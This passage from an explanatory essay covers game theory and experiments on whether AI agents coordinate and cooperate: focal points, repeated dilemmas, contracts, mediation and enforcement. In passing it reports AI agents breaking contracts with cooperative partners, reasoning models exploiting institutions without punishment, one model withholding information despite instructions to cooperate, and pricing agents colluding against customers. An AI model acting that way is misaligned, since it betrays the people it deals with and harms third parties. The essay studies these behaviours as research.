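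A November 2026 study by the same team, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, helps separate what better reasoning could fix from what it couldn't. Nine agents each had one job left and one last chance to submit it. Server A could process six jobs and server B two, so the group could complete eight. The agents couldn't communicate, but they all saw a record showing that A, which had been out of service, was working again. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent almost every job to A and completed about six. The fifth model tested, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, favoured B and completed 4.9.

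If everyone else chooses A, an agent has a 6 in 9 chance of success there but is certain to succeed at B. Ezaki and colleagues calculated that self-interested agents who knew the numbers and reasoned correctly would each choose A with probability 0.81, completing 7.29 jobs on average. Agents who cared about the group's total would choose A with probability 0.74 and complete 7.40. Better reasoning could therefore recover most of the two lost jobs, and a more cooperative disposition could recover slightly more. But identical agents choosing independently can't reliably complete all eight, however well they reason, because sometimes too many will choose the same server.

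Giving the agents something that distinguishes them can close the remaining gap. In a follow-up test, showing each agent a different random number, with no instructions for using it, raised Sol's average from 6.00 to 7.25 jobs and Gemini's from 5.04 to 7.25. Showing all nine agents the same number lowered Sol's average to 5.12, because whole groups reacted to it in the same way. Haiku's agents ignored the numbers until they were given a rule that sent low numbers to B and the rest to A, which they followed perfectly. They still completed only 7.46 jobs on average, because the number of agents with low numbers varied. Numbering the agents one to nine and sending the last two to B would have completed all eight.

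### Is cooperation a skill?

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) argue in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that cooperation isn't a capability developers can scale up. They define cooperation as the process by which a society settles on good equilibria and avoids bad ones. They call AI "solipsistic" when developers build it as though the rest of the world won't change. Once the system is in use, people, institutions and other AI systems adapt to it, and the patterns it learned stop holding. For example, AI booking agents might make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants would respond by overbooking, and the city could end up with empty tables in fully booked restaurants.

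Trivedi and colleagues doubt that a more capable system could predict these reactions, because nobody has data on how the world will respond to a system that has never existed. A forecast can also change what it predicts, as the traffic warning did. They argue that even with perfect predictions, a system that imposed the best outcome on everyone would lack legitimacy, and people might resist it.

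Their claim is partly true by definition, because no single agent's skill can amount to cooperation if cooperation is a process that involves everyone. But when the conventions are equally good, skilled agents would probably get through that process more successfully. They need only a shared history, a label that both can see, or a source of random numbers. If they can talk, they can even turn a single encounter into a repeated one. Before driving, each proposes a side of the road at random until the proposals match, and neither has any reason to lie.

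This is consistent with the paper's mathematics. Trivedi and colleagues prove that training a system to exploit past patterns more aggressively can make it perform worse in use, but they assume that other agents' adaptations harm it. Their result therefore applies to cases where interests conflict, like the phantom reservations, and not to cases where everyone wants to match, because there adaptation helps.

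Their argument about timing is stronger. Two cars on a collision course may have no time to communicate, so their manufacturers need to have agreed on a rule already. A society can also get locked into a bad convention. An agent that knows of a better one still has to follow the old one until enough others switch, however capable it is.

### When each side prefers a different convention

Suppose two companies need a common file format, and each would rather use its own. If both adopt the same format, the company that owns it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they fail to agree, both get 0.

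Both companies prefer either format to none, but each now prefers its own. If they choose independently and neither has a special claim, the symmetric equilibrium has each company insist on its own format with probability 2/3. They then agree only 4/9 of the time and average 2/3 each, less than the 1 a company gets when both use the other's format. If they could agree to toss a coin and abide by it, each would average 1.5. But a company that would rather hold out for 2 may refuse the toss, and if both commit in advance to holding out, they get nothing.

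Focal points can help here too. Aharon and colleagues tested this with a game in which two players each assign every disk on a board to one of them. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose 20% of it. A natural solution is to give each disk to the nearer player. The researchers paired AI models with recorded human choices. The human side averaged 18.8 points against the smaller gpt-oss-20B and 32.0 against gpt-oss-120B, while both models averaged about 28.5, so pairs with the larger model wasted far fewer points. Increasing the reasoning setting made little difference.

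Talking can also prevent a mismatch, but it may not lead to the best agreement. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (2020) analyses players who know how much they care about each option but not how much the other player does. In the equilibria that further talks would not change, players reveal which option they prefer but not how strongly. They always coordinate, but when they prefer different options, the strength of their preferences doesn't affect which one they choose. The two companies could therefore settle on a format that is slightly more convenient for one and far more expensive for the other.

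## What makes cooperation rational when each side gains by defecting?

Once two companies have adopted the same file format, neither gains by dropping it alone, so the arrangement holds without enforcement. But the traders who exchange sealed bags are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by sending an empty bag. If both send full bags, each gets 2, and if both send empty ones, each gets 1. If only one sends a full bag, that trader gets 0 and the other gets 3. Game theorists call sending a full bag cooperating and sending an empty one defecting.

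### Why better reasoning makes defection surer

Whatever the other trader does, sending a full bag lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that traders need to know only their own payoffs to see that sending an empty bag is better for them. A careless trader might cooperate by mistake, and better reasoning would lead them to defect.

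In some dilemmas, players reach the bad outcome only by thinking several steps ahead. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests AI models on one example, the traveller's dilemma. Two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, each seller earns that amount. If they differ, the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Both could earn $5, but a seller who expects the other to charge $5 can earn $6 by charging $4. If both expect a price of $4, each does better by charging $3, and the same reasoning then leads them to $2. Two sellers who stop after one step earn $4 each, while two who follow the reasoning to the end earn $2 each.

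Acting in turn doesn't help either. The philosopher David Hume described two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Both would gain if each helped with the other's harvest, but whoever gets help first has no selfish reason to return it the next day. The other farmer foresees this and doesn't help, so both lose their harvests.

A trader who cared about the other's payoff at least half as much as their own would send the full bag, because the other's gain of 2 would make up for their own loss of 1. But caring that much would be a change in what the trader wants, which greater skill at prediction or planning does not produce.

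### How the future changes the calculation

Suppose both traders know they will exchange bags exactly 100 times. In the last round they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Since nothing they do in round 99 can change that, they defect in round 99 too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier round, so they defect from the start.

Real people don't always defect in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play one 100 times, and the pair sometimes cooperated. The mathematician John Nash thought this was because people can't reason backwards through so many moves. If Nash was right, better reasoners might cooperate less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it may seem unfortunate for cooperation to depend on a lack of knowledge or ability.

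But the backward argument needs more than good reasoning. Each trader must be certain that the other is rational, that the other is equally certain, and so on, and must stay certain even after a long run of full bags. If each thinks the other might simply copy its partner's last move, even perfect reasoners can cooperate until shortly before the end.

The argument can't get started at all if nobody knows which round is the last. Suppose that after every exchange there is a probability *δ* of another. Both traders follow a rule known as grim trigger: cooperate until the other defects, then always defect. If neither ever defects, each expects a total of

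2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2/(1 − *δ*).

A trader who defects now gets 3, and then 1 in every later round:

3 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *δ* gives 2 ≥ 3 − 2*δ*, so *δ* must be at least 1/2.

The same answer follows without the algebra. Defecting gains a trader 1 immediately and loses 1 in every later round, so it brings no net gain if the traders expect at least one more round on average. They expect one more when *δ* is 1/2 and four more when *δ* is 0.8. The threat to defect forever is also believable, because after a defection each trader expects the other to keep defecting, and the best reply to that is to defect too.

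The threshold depends on the stakes and on what the traders can observe. If the payoff for cheating an honest partner were 6 instead of 3, *δ* would have to be at least 0.8. If the payoff stayed at 3 but the victim had only an even chance of tracing the empty bag to the sender, *δ* would have to be at least 2/3. A good reasoner can calculate these thresholds, but whether the traders will meet again depends on their circumstances.

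### Permanent defection remains an equilibrium

Grim trigger is one example of a much more general result, which game theorists call the folk theorem because they all knew it before anyone published it. Roughly, if players are likely enough to meet again, they can sustain almost any pattern of play in equilibrium, as long as each player averages more than the minimum the others could hold them to. For the traders, that minimum is 1 per round, so they can sustain cooperation every day, every other day or one day in ten.

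The two traders can also defect forever, because neither gains by sending full bags to someone who will always cheat. *Folk Theorems for the Observable Implications of Repeated Games* (Rasmusen, 1992) showed that even a stricter definition of equilibrium rules out almost no behaviour over a limited period. So if we watched two traders cheat each other daily for a year, we couldn't conclude that either was irrational.

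Here are the traders' expected totals when *δ* is 0.8 and each chooses between grim trigger and permanent defection:

| | Column plays grim trigger | Column always defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays grim trigger** | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| **Row always defects** | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

The choice between grim trigger and permanent defection is a stag hunt, because each strategy is the best reply to itself. Row should cooperate if Column is at least 25% likely to do so. If *δ* were exactly 1/2, Row would have to be certain that Column would cooperate, so cooperation is very fragile when it is barely possible.

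Reasoning couldn't solve the traders' problem without repetition, but with repetition it can therefore help them look for a shared expectation to settle on.

No single rule is best against every opponent. In the early 1980s, the political scientist Robert Axelrod held two tournaments for computer programs playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move, won both. It resumes cooperating once the opponent does, whereas grim trigger never cooperates again after the opponent defects once, even by mistake. But tit for tat finished 14th out of 50 in the later tournament that most closely copied Axelrod's.

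### Four kinds of enforcement

Tewolde and colleagues compare repetition with three other mechanisms that can make cooperation rational. None of them removes the players' original moves or adds outside money.

Reputation can make cooperation rational when partners change every round but can see each other's records. A trader who cheats today may receive empty bags from strangers tomorrow. Ideally the record also shows whom the trader cheated, because otherwise a trader who sends an empty bag to punish a known cheat looks like a cheat too.

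A mediator is a third party who can act for the players. Suppose a mediator promises to send full bags for both traders if both sign up, and an empty bag for a trader who signs up alone. If both sign up, each gets 2, whereas a trader who stays out while the other signs up gets at most 1. Signing up alone is safe because the mediator defects on that trader's behalf.

A contract changes the payoffs. Suppose both traders agree that anyone who sends an empty bag pays the other 2. Cheating an honest partner now earns 3 − 2 = 1, while sending a full bag earns 2. Against a cheat, a full bag still earns 2 because the cheat owes compensation. An empty bag earns 1. Sending a full bag is now better whatever the other trader does.

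| Mechanism | What it needs from outside the players' heads |
|---|---|
| Repetition | A good chance of meeting the same partner again, and a way to see what the partner did |
| Reputation | Accurate records that others can read, and identities that cheats can't discard |
| Mediation | A third party that can act for the players and will stick to its announced plan |
| Contracts | Something to pay with, a way to verify what happened, and someone to collect the payment |

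Tewolde and colleagues prove that each mechanism can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium, provided that, for repetition and reputation, another round is likely enough. But permanent defection remains an equilibrium under all four. For example, if each trader expects the other to reject the contract, neither loses anything by rejecting it too. Talking beforehand, letting one player commit to a move first, or hiring an adviser who only recommends moves doesn't help, because a trader still gains 1 more by handing over an empty bag than a full one.

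### What AI models did with the mechanisms

Tewolde and colleagues tested whether AI agents could use these mechanisms. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They told each model to maximise its own points and matched the models in every combination.

The models played four dilemmas: the prisoner's dilemma with the traders' payoffs, the traveller's dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest money with another, who then decides whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players decide whether to put money in a pot, which grows by half and pays out equally to all three.

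In the repeated games, the models were told that there was an 80% chance of another round, and they could see the last three rounds. In the mediation and contract games, each model proposed a mediator or contract, and the models voted on the proposals and then decided whether to use the winner.

Without a mechanism, the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Since every model had instructions to maximise its own points, defecting was the correct choice.

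In the table below, 0% is what the models would earn if everyone defected and 100% is what they would earn if everyone cooperated. The last column gives the result after simulated selection.

| Mechanism | Share of the gain recovered | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, showing the partner's record | 32% | not tested |
| Reputation, also showing the records of past partners | 23% | not tested |
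| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Repetition worked much better in some games than in others. It recovered 89% of the gain in the trust game and 77% in the prisoner's dilemma, but only about a third in each of the other two. Contracts recovered between 71% and 88% in every game, but didn't always divide the gain fairly between models. Gemini without reasoning averaged more than it would have earned under full cooperation, while Claude, which Tewolde and colleagues describe as sometimes overly nice, recovered only 56%.

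Reputation worked badly, although in theory it can sustain full cooperation. The models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Showing them more of the record made the results slightly worse. Better reasoners could probably make much better use of the same information.

Capability also helped with designing enforcement. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other player did, as did 94% in the public goods game. Because the players voted, one good proposal was often enough for everyone. The weaker models had more trouble following through. GPT-4o sometimes identified signing up with the mediator as its best move but still chose at random, in order to "stay unpredictable".

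### Why selection can help or hurt

Tewolde and colleagues tested selection by simulating 1,000 steps in which users moved towards whichever models earned more. Cooperation died out when there was no mechanism but rose to 90–100% under repetition, mediation and contracts.

Suppose half of a population always cooperates, half always defects, and everyone plays one round with a random partner for the traders' payoffs. Cooperators average (2 + 0)/2 = 1 and defectors average (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so defectors spread, even though everyone earns less as they do. In the repeated game with *δ* at 0.8, if half the population uses grim trigger and half always defects, grim trigger players average (10 + 4)/2 = 7 and defectors average (7 + 5)/2 = 6, so the cooperative strategy spreads.

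But the result depends on where the population starts. If fewer than a quarter of the players used grim trigger, permanent defection would earn more, and selection would reduce cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues started with equal numbers of each model, which happened to put their population above the threshold.

The test also changed only how common each of the six models was, so none could evolve a new way to cheat, such as forging a record or finding a loophole in a contract. The test is therefore good evidence that cooperation can survive competition for higher payoffs, but weaker evidence that it would survive much more inventive opponents.

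### Who builds and polices the mechanism?

In the *CoopEval* experiments, software recorded every move accurately, carried out the mediator's plan and collected all the payments. The models designed contracts but didn't have to enforce them.

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when nobody enforces a contract. Two AI agents negotiated a catering deal, then exchanged payments and deliveries over several weeks. Depending on the set-up, agents broke their contracts with cooperative partners in 16% to 90% of episodes. They still did so when the researchers made the contracts easier to fulfil, so inability can't be the whole explanation. Instructions not to defect, or institutional incentives against it, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%.

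In the experiments in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), the contracts that AI agents wrote for themselves were more useful when they were enforced. The agents crossed a board of coloured squares and needed each other's chips to pay for some of the moves. An agent's promise to pay for a partner's later moves was worth little if the agent could break it. Agents cooperated more when software carried out their contracts automatically than when they relied on ordinary trading. In one version, a separate AI model judged which moves the agreement covered. Wyse and colleagues also note that people can start and stop AI agents at will, so the agents may lack the stable reputations that support cooperation among humans.

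People can sometimes sustain cooperation without an outside authority. In *Covenants With and Without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) point out that fishers, irrigators and herders have repeatedly made their own rules, watched one another and punished rule-breakers. But these groups already shared a resource that gave them reason to keep dealing with each other, and they could see at least some of what their neighbours did.

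Punishment also creates a second social dilemma. The punisher bears the burden while the whole group benefits, so each member would rather leave it to someone else. One solution is to punish members who fail to punish, but then everyone needs to know who failed to punish whom.

AI agents haven't readily solved this problem for themselves. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let groups of six agents write and vote on their own rules. In 30 runs, the agents never proposed that members pay to punish free-riders, although an automated search for good rules reliably found this solution. The agents did suggest penalties, such as 5% for low contributions, but didn't say who would impose them. In the public goods game, the rules from the search scored 0.47 on a measure of productivity, survival and lack of harm, compared with 0.38 for the agents' own rules.

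When the researchers changed the game so that contributing destroyed value, the imposed rules still made everyone contribute and produced the worst results, while the agents who wrote their own rules adapted.

Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, let five agents sharing a simulated fishery pass laws written as short computer programs. A run succeeded if the group lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved. When fish were plentiful, lawmaking raised the success rate from 52.5% to 75%, though this result isn't statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake couldn't feed everyone, the success rate was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. Extended reasoning raised it to 27.5%, and in every successful run the group survived by reducing its number of members.

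The agents often drafted laws to expel someone but rarely passed them. In a separate test, voters approved the same expulsion law 8% of the time when a preview named the victim and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen later. The agents supplied only the rules, though, because the simulation carried them out automatically.

Capable agents might also avoid enforcement when they have the choice. In an experiment from *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), as described in *PAVE* (2026), reasoning models could choose between an institution that punished free-riders and one that didn't. They systematically chose the one without punishment and exploited it. A perfect reasoner would join the institution with punishment if it expected others to join and cooperate there, so this looks partly like another failure to reach the better equilibrium.

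Very capable agents could create enforcement where none exists if they expect to keep meeting and can observe each other. They can agree on records and punishments, and the folk theorem shows that such arrangements can sustain themselves. They can also split one large exchange into many small ones, so that an agent that cheats early risks losing the rest, although a known last instalment brings back the problem of backward induction. But two strangers who meet once, with no shared records and nothing to pledge, can't enforce even a perfectly designed contract unless they can bind themselves in a way that the other can check.

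An enforcer also has its own interests. In the Nobel lecture *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) contrasted the Roman poet Juvenal, who thought guards couldn't be trusted, with Plato, who thought it absurd that guardians should need oversight.

The prospect of future work can also keep an arbitrator honest, but only when a bribe is worth less than the fees the arbitrator would expect to lose by taking it. Suppose an arbitrator earns a fee of 1 per case, has an 80% chance of getting another case after each one, and would lose all future work if caught taking a bribe. The future fees are worth 4 on average. If detection is certain, a bribe of 3 isn't worth taking but a bribe of 5 is. An arbitrator who is reliable in small disputes may therefore take a bribe in a large one, where the parties have reason to offer more.

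## Do more capable people and AI models cooperate more?

To keep exchanging full bags every day, traders have to see that honesty benefits them over time and pass up an easy gain at each exchange. Better reasoners might be better at both. If so, they should cooperate more than others in games that are likely to continue, but not in games where nobody gains by breaking an agreement. Experiments with people fit this prediction well. Results from AI models are harder to interpret, because developers train the models to behave in different ways and researchers have tested them under very different rules.

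### Intelligence and repeated games

In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) gave students a test of abstract reasoning, then had them play games for money in groups of students with similar scores. Hardly any of the students guessed how the groups had been formed. In the prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earned 48 points each and two defectors earned 25 each. If only one player defected, that player earned 50 and the other earned 12. After every round, there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another. When a game ended, everyone started again with a new partner.

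High-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates at first. As the session went on, cooperation rose to 80–90% in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring ones.

The high scorers don't seem to have been nicer people. They were no more likely to say they cooperated because it was right, and when the chance of another round was only 50%, they mostly cooperated as little as everyone else. By contrast, groups of more agreeable people, as measured by a personality questionnaire, started out about 10 percentage points more cooperative than less agreeable groups, but the difference became small as both gained experience.

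Cooperation was still a possible equilibrium in the shorter games. A player who betrays a partner playing grim trigger gains 2 points immediately but loses 23 in each later round, so betrayal loses points overall even with only one more round to come. Deciding whether to trust a stranger is harder. If the stranger will either play grim trigger or always defect, playing grim trigger is better than always defecting when the chance that the stranger also plays it is at least 16% in the longer games, or at least 38% in the shorter ones.

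Proto and colleagues found no gap between the groups in the stag hunt, where both soon hunted stag and kept doing so. In a game like the two companies' choice of file format, players in both groups agreed on an outcome about equally often, although high scorers were more likely to take turns getting their way. The gap returned when the game included a fair compromise that either player could gain by abandoning.

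So intelligence mattered where breaking an agreement brings a gain now and a larger loss later. A stag hunter who switches to hares loses immediately, so there is no temptation to resist. Proto and colleagues link the gap to what psychologists call goal neglect, in which people fail to apply a rule that they know and can even state. Low scorers were more likely to defect straight after a round in which both players had cooperated, which none of the commonly used strategies called for.

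Small slips like these add up. If two players each keep cooperating with probability 99% per round, both cooperate for all ten rounds 82% of the time. If the probability is 95%, they do so only 36% of the time.

### When partners make mistakes

A player's best strategy also depends on how reliable their partners are. *Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) compared mixed groups with separate groups of high and low scorers. Mixing raised cooperation on average and made the low scorers better off, but the high scorers earned less than they did among themselves. The high scorers also became less forgiving after a partner defected. The researchers' model predicts this, because harsh strategies do relatively better when partners often make mistakes. By the second half of the experiment, the mixed groups cooperated about as much as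 the high-scoring groups, while the low-scoring groups still cooperated less.

A close replication, *Intelligence and strategy choice in indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (2025), confirmed the main pattern. Intelligence did not predict whether people cooperated in the first round of a game. More intelligent players were more likely to make their cooperation depend on their partner's, and they followed their strategies with fewer errors.

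Consistency, which is distinct from intelligence, also helps people cooperate. Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026), in *Rationality and Cooperation*, had 256 people make 25 choices between risky investments, then measured how well the choices fitted a single set of preferences. The most consistent quarter of the players approached 80% cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, compared with about 50% for the rest. They conclude that intelligence helps people keep track of what their strategy requires, and consistency helps them do it.

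Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues report in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell when experimenters told players about each other's intelligence. The more intelligent players had less trust in partners who were less intelligent. Their caution may have been reasonable if they expected those partners to make more mistakes, but it still made cooperation harder.

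### Learning agents and reasoning models

An early experiment found that greater capability could make AI agents either more or less cooperative. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Joel Leibo and colleagues trained agents by trial and error in two simple video games. In the first, agents gathered apples and could use a beam to knock a rival out of play for a while. Agents with larger neural networks attacked more. In the second, two wolves chased prey and earned more if both were nearby at the catch, and agents with larger networks cooperated more. Attacking was harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together was harder to learn than hunting alone, so agents with larger networks were better at learning the more difficult behaviour in each game.

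Language models start a game with habits from their training. *Corrupted by Reasoning* compared conventional models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds together. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into its group's pot, which grew by 60% before the group shared it equally. Conventional models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, and reasoning models between 5.4 and 12.6.

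Each copy could also choose to join a group with punishments and rewards. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-mini joined only 28% of the time, but o3-mini joined every time at its medium reasoning setting.

Since the models differed in many other ways, the comparison can't show that reasoning itself made them less generous. Varying how much a single model reasons is a fairer test, and it gave the opposite result. Average contributions from o3-mini rose from 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. However, the researchers ran the high setting only once, and its players earned an average of 37 tokens per round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. Punishment therefore removed more tokens than contributions added.

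The instructions also gave the models no goal. A model that contributed nothing may have guessed that it was supposed to collect as many tokens as possible for itself, rather than discovered something about cooperation. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Li and Shirado (2025) also found that reasoning models can cooperate less than conventional ones.

### Similar skills, different dispositions

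*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far, covering 25 models from seven developers across 38 games. Every model coordinated between 62% and 85% of the time in games such as the stag hunt, but cooperation in social dilemmas ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability.

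Successive models from two developers moved in opposite directions:

| | Oldest | Middle | Newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI's Mini models** | GPT-4o Mini: 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini: 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini: 6.3% |
| **Google's Flash models** | Gemini 2.0: 8.3% | Gemini 2.5: 28.5% | Gemini 3: 56.8% |

General improvement can't explain both trends. Differences in training probably explain much of the divergence, although the experiment can't show which part of the training caused it.

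Within a generation, larger models often cooperated more. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated about 40% of the time and its larger models about 70%. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, far more than the small GPT-5 models. But Affonso tested the nine frontier models only against simple programs with fixed strategies, and ran each match-up only once. The smaller models also played one another, so the difference in opponents may explain some of the apparent effect of size.

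### Why the opponent matters so much

The prisoner's dilemma in Affonso's experiment lasted ten rounds and paid 3 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. A player who defected alone got 5 and the other got 0. Here are the totals that three strategies would earn against three simple opponents:

| Strategy | Against tit for tat | Against constant cooperation | Against constant defection |
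|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 14 | 50 | 10 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Tit for tat, but defect in round 10 | 32 | 32 | 9 |

Tit for tat cooperates in every round against the first two opponents but only once against the third, so the same strategy could have a cooperation rate of 100% or 10%, depending on the opponent.

The table also shows that a low cooperation rate isn't necessarily a sign of good reasoning. GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 2% of the time even after its partner had cooperated. Always defecting is right against an opponent who will defect anyway or who never retaliates, but against tit for tat it loses more than half of the available points. Backward induction doesn't justify always defecting in this case, because tit for tat is a fixed rule and not a player who reasons about the game.

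Models also behaved very differently in the last round, when retaliation was no longer possible. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. It rarely cooperated with partners who had just defected, which may explain much of the remaining 43%. A model that maximizes only its own points should defect in the last round, as Gemini did, because defecting against a cooperative partner earns 2 extra points. Better reasoning would therefore make a selfish model cooperate slightly less if it had been cooperating through the last round, but much more if it had been defecting from the start.

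*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) paired AI models with two kinds of scripted partner in a 20-round prisoner's dilemma. Generous partners always rewarded cooperation and often forgave defection. Extortionate partners cooperated just enough to encourage the model to keep cooperating while they took the larger share. Three reasoning models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, cooperated on average 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones.

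The models distinguished sharply between the two kinds of partner, which an average over both hides. Claude 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time overall, the same as the older Claude 3.5, but the newer models were much better at recognising when cooperation was clearly best. In a control game where cooperating gave the higher payoff whatever the partner did, the older models cooperated only about 60% of the time and the newer ones 100%. The newer models still did better than the older ones when the researchers reduced their thinking time, so longer thinking probably doesn't fully explain the improvement.

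An extortionate partner's strategy ties the two players' scores together, so over a long game a player earns more by giving in than by refusing to cooperate, even though the partner gains more still. Refusing makes more sense against a partner who might learn to offer a fairer deal, but these partners couldn't learn.

The models again differed in the final round. With generous partners, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the researchers had said its partner had a good reputation, but Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated at the end of Affonso's games. Models from the same family can therefore behave differently when the framing and opponents change.

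### More memory, less trust

Retaliation requires some memory, but more memory doesn't always increase cooperation. Liu and colleagues had copies of seven open-weight models play four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of another round after each. They told the models to maximise their long-term rewards and varied how many past rounds the models could see, from none to 80. Longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21% when it could see 80.

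With the same 80-round history, the much larger GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, more than the smaller model did. But size made almost no difference in a public goods game with that history, where the larger model cooperated 4% of the time and the smaller one 5%.

The content of the history, rather than its length, seems to have reduced cooperation. When Liu and colleagues replaced 78 of the 80 rounds in a trust game with invented records of cooperation, the models became much more cooperative. Many of the models kept returning to old defections that no longer predicted anything, which a good reasoner could have ignored. Asking the models to write out their reasoning often made them cooperate even less. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated every time without written reasoning and 7% of the time with it.

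By contrast, training a model to reason about the future increased its cooperation. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of forward-looking reasoning from the public goods game. With an 80-round history, its cooperation in the trust game, which it hadn't trained on, rose from 35% to 100%. They interpret this as the model learning to think further ahead. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned that cooperating was the expected answer.

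### What the goal and the rules leave open

Differences in the players' goals and the rules explain some of the disagreement between these experiments. Models told to maximise their own points were right to defect in *CoopEval*'s one-off dilemmas, but would often be right to cooperate in a repeated game. So the same model can look cooperative in one experiment and selfish in another without reasoning badly in either.

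Instructions to cooperate don't always work, though. In the information-sharing experiment, o3 received them and still withheld information. Better reasoning may also do little to make a model cooperate if its training has taught it to treat every exchange as a contest.

We can't tell from the human results how far the benefits of intelligence extend. High scorers cooperated more, largely because they made fewer mistakes. Once two players follow their strategies perfectly, they can improve further only by choosing better strategies or trusting each other sooner. More intelligent people were also no more willing to cooperate in a first encounter, which is the only encounter that traders who never meet again will have.

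These games also show players the payoffs, the possible actions and usually exactly what the other player did. In a real negotiation, the parties may have to discover that a joint project is possible, or work out whether a late delivery was a betrayal or an accident. Greater capability could help more there than in a game with two choices, but it could also help a party find ways to cheat that the game doesn't include.

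Models have little reason to treat points in a short game like money or power, so their behaviour in a prisoner's dilemma may not carry over to a decision with large consequences. Affonso planned to vary the goals and the stories around the games but did not do so at scale. He also notes that nobody has tested whether the same pattern holds in ordinary negotiations. Scripted partners also cannot look for a model's weaknesses. A human or AI rival that knew a model always cooperated in the final round could wait until that round to defect.

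Even reliable cooperation between models may be bad for everyone else. Affonso cites experiments in which price-setting agents learned to collude without anyone programming them to. Two such sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, and their customers are better off if both defect.

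## How much conflict comes from misjudgement that better forecasting would remove?

Unlike players in a laboratory game, who can usually see their payoffs on the screen, two governments on the edge of war have to estimate theirs, and both may be too optimistic.

In the earlier example of a prize of 100, fighting costs each side 10 and each has a 50% chance of winning. If both think their chance is 70%, each expects 70 − 10 = 60 from fighting. No division of 100 gives both sides 60, so they fight, although each can really expect only 40.

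More generally, suppose A puts its own chance of winning at *p* and B puts its own at *r*. If fighting costs them *a* and *b*, A will hold out for at least 100*p* − *a* and B for at least 100*r* − *b*. Those demands fit within 100 only if

*p* + *r* − 1 ≤ (*a* + *b*)/100.

The left side is the combined overconfidence, because two accurate estimates would add up to 1. The right side is the total cost of fighting as a share of the prize. In the example, the overconfidence is 0.4 and the cost is 0.2, so there is no deal. If each side put its chances at 55%, they could still agree on any split that gave A between 45 and 55. Once both learn that the odds are even, the range is 40 to 60 again.

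The less damage a war would do, the less overconfidence it takes to cause one. If the prize were worth 100 and fighting would do only 2 in damage to each side, it would be enough for both to put their own chances of winning at 53%. Misjudgement causes war only when the two sides disagree about their chances. If both wrongly believed that A would win 70% of the time, B would accept a worse deal than it needed to, but there would be no war.

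### Overconfidence and fear

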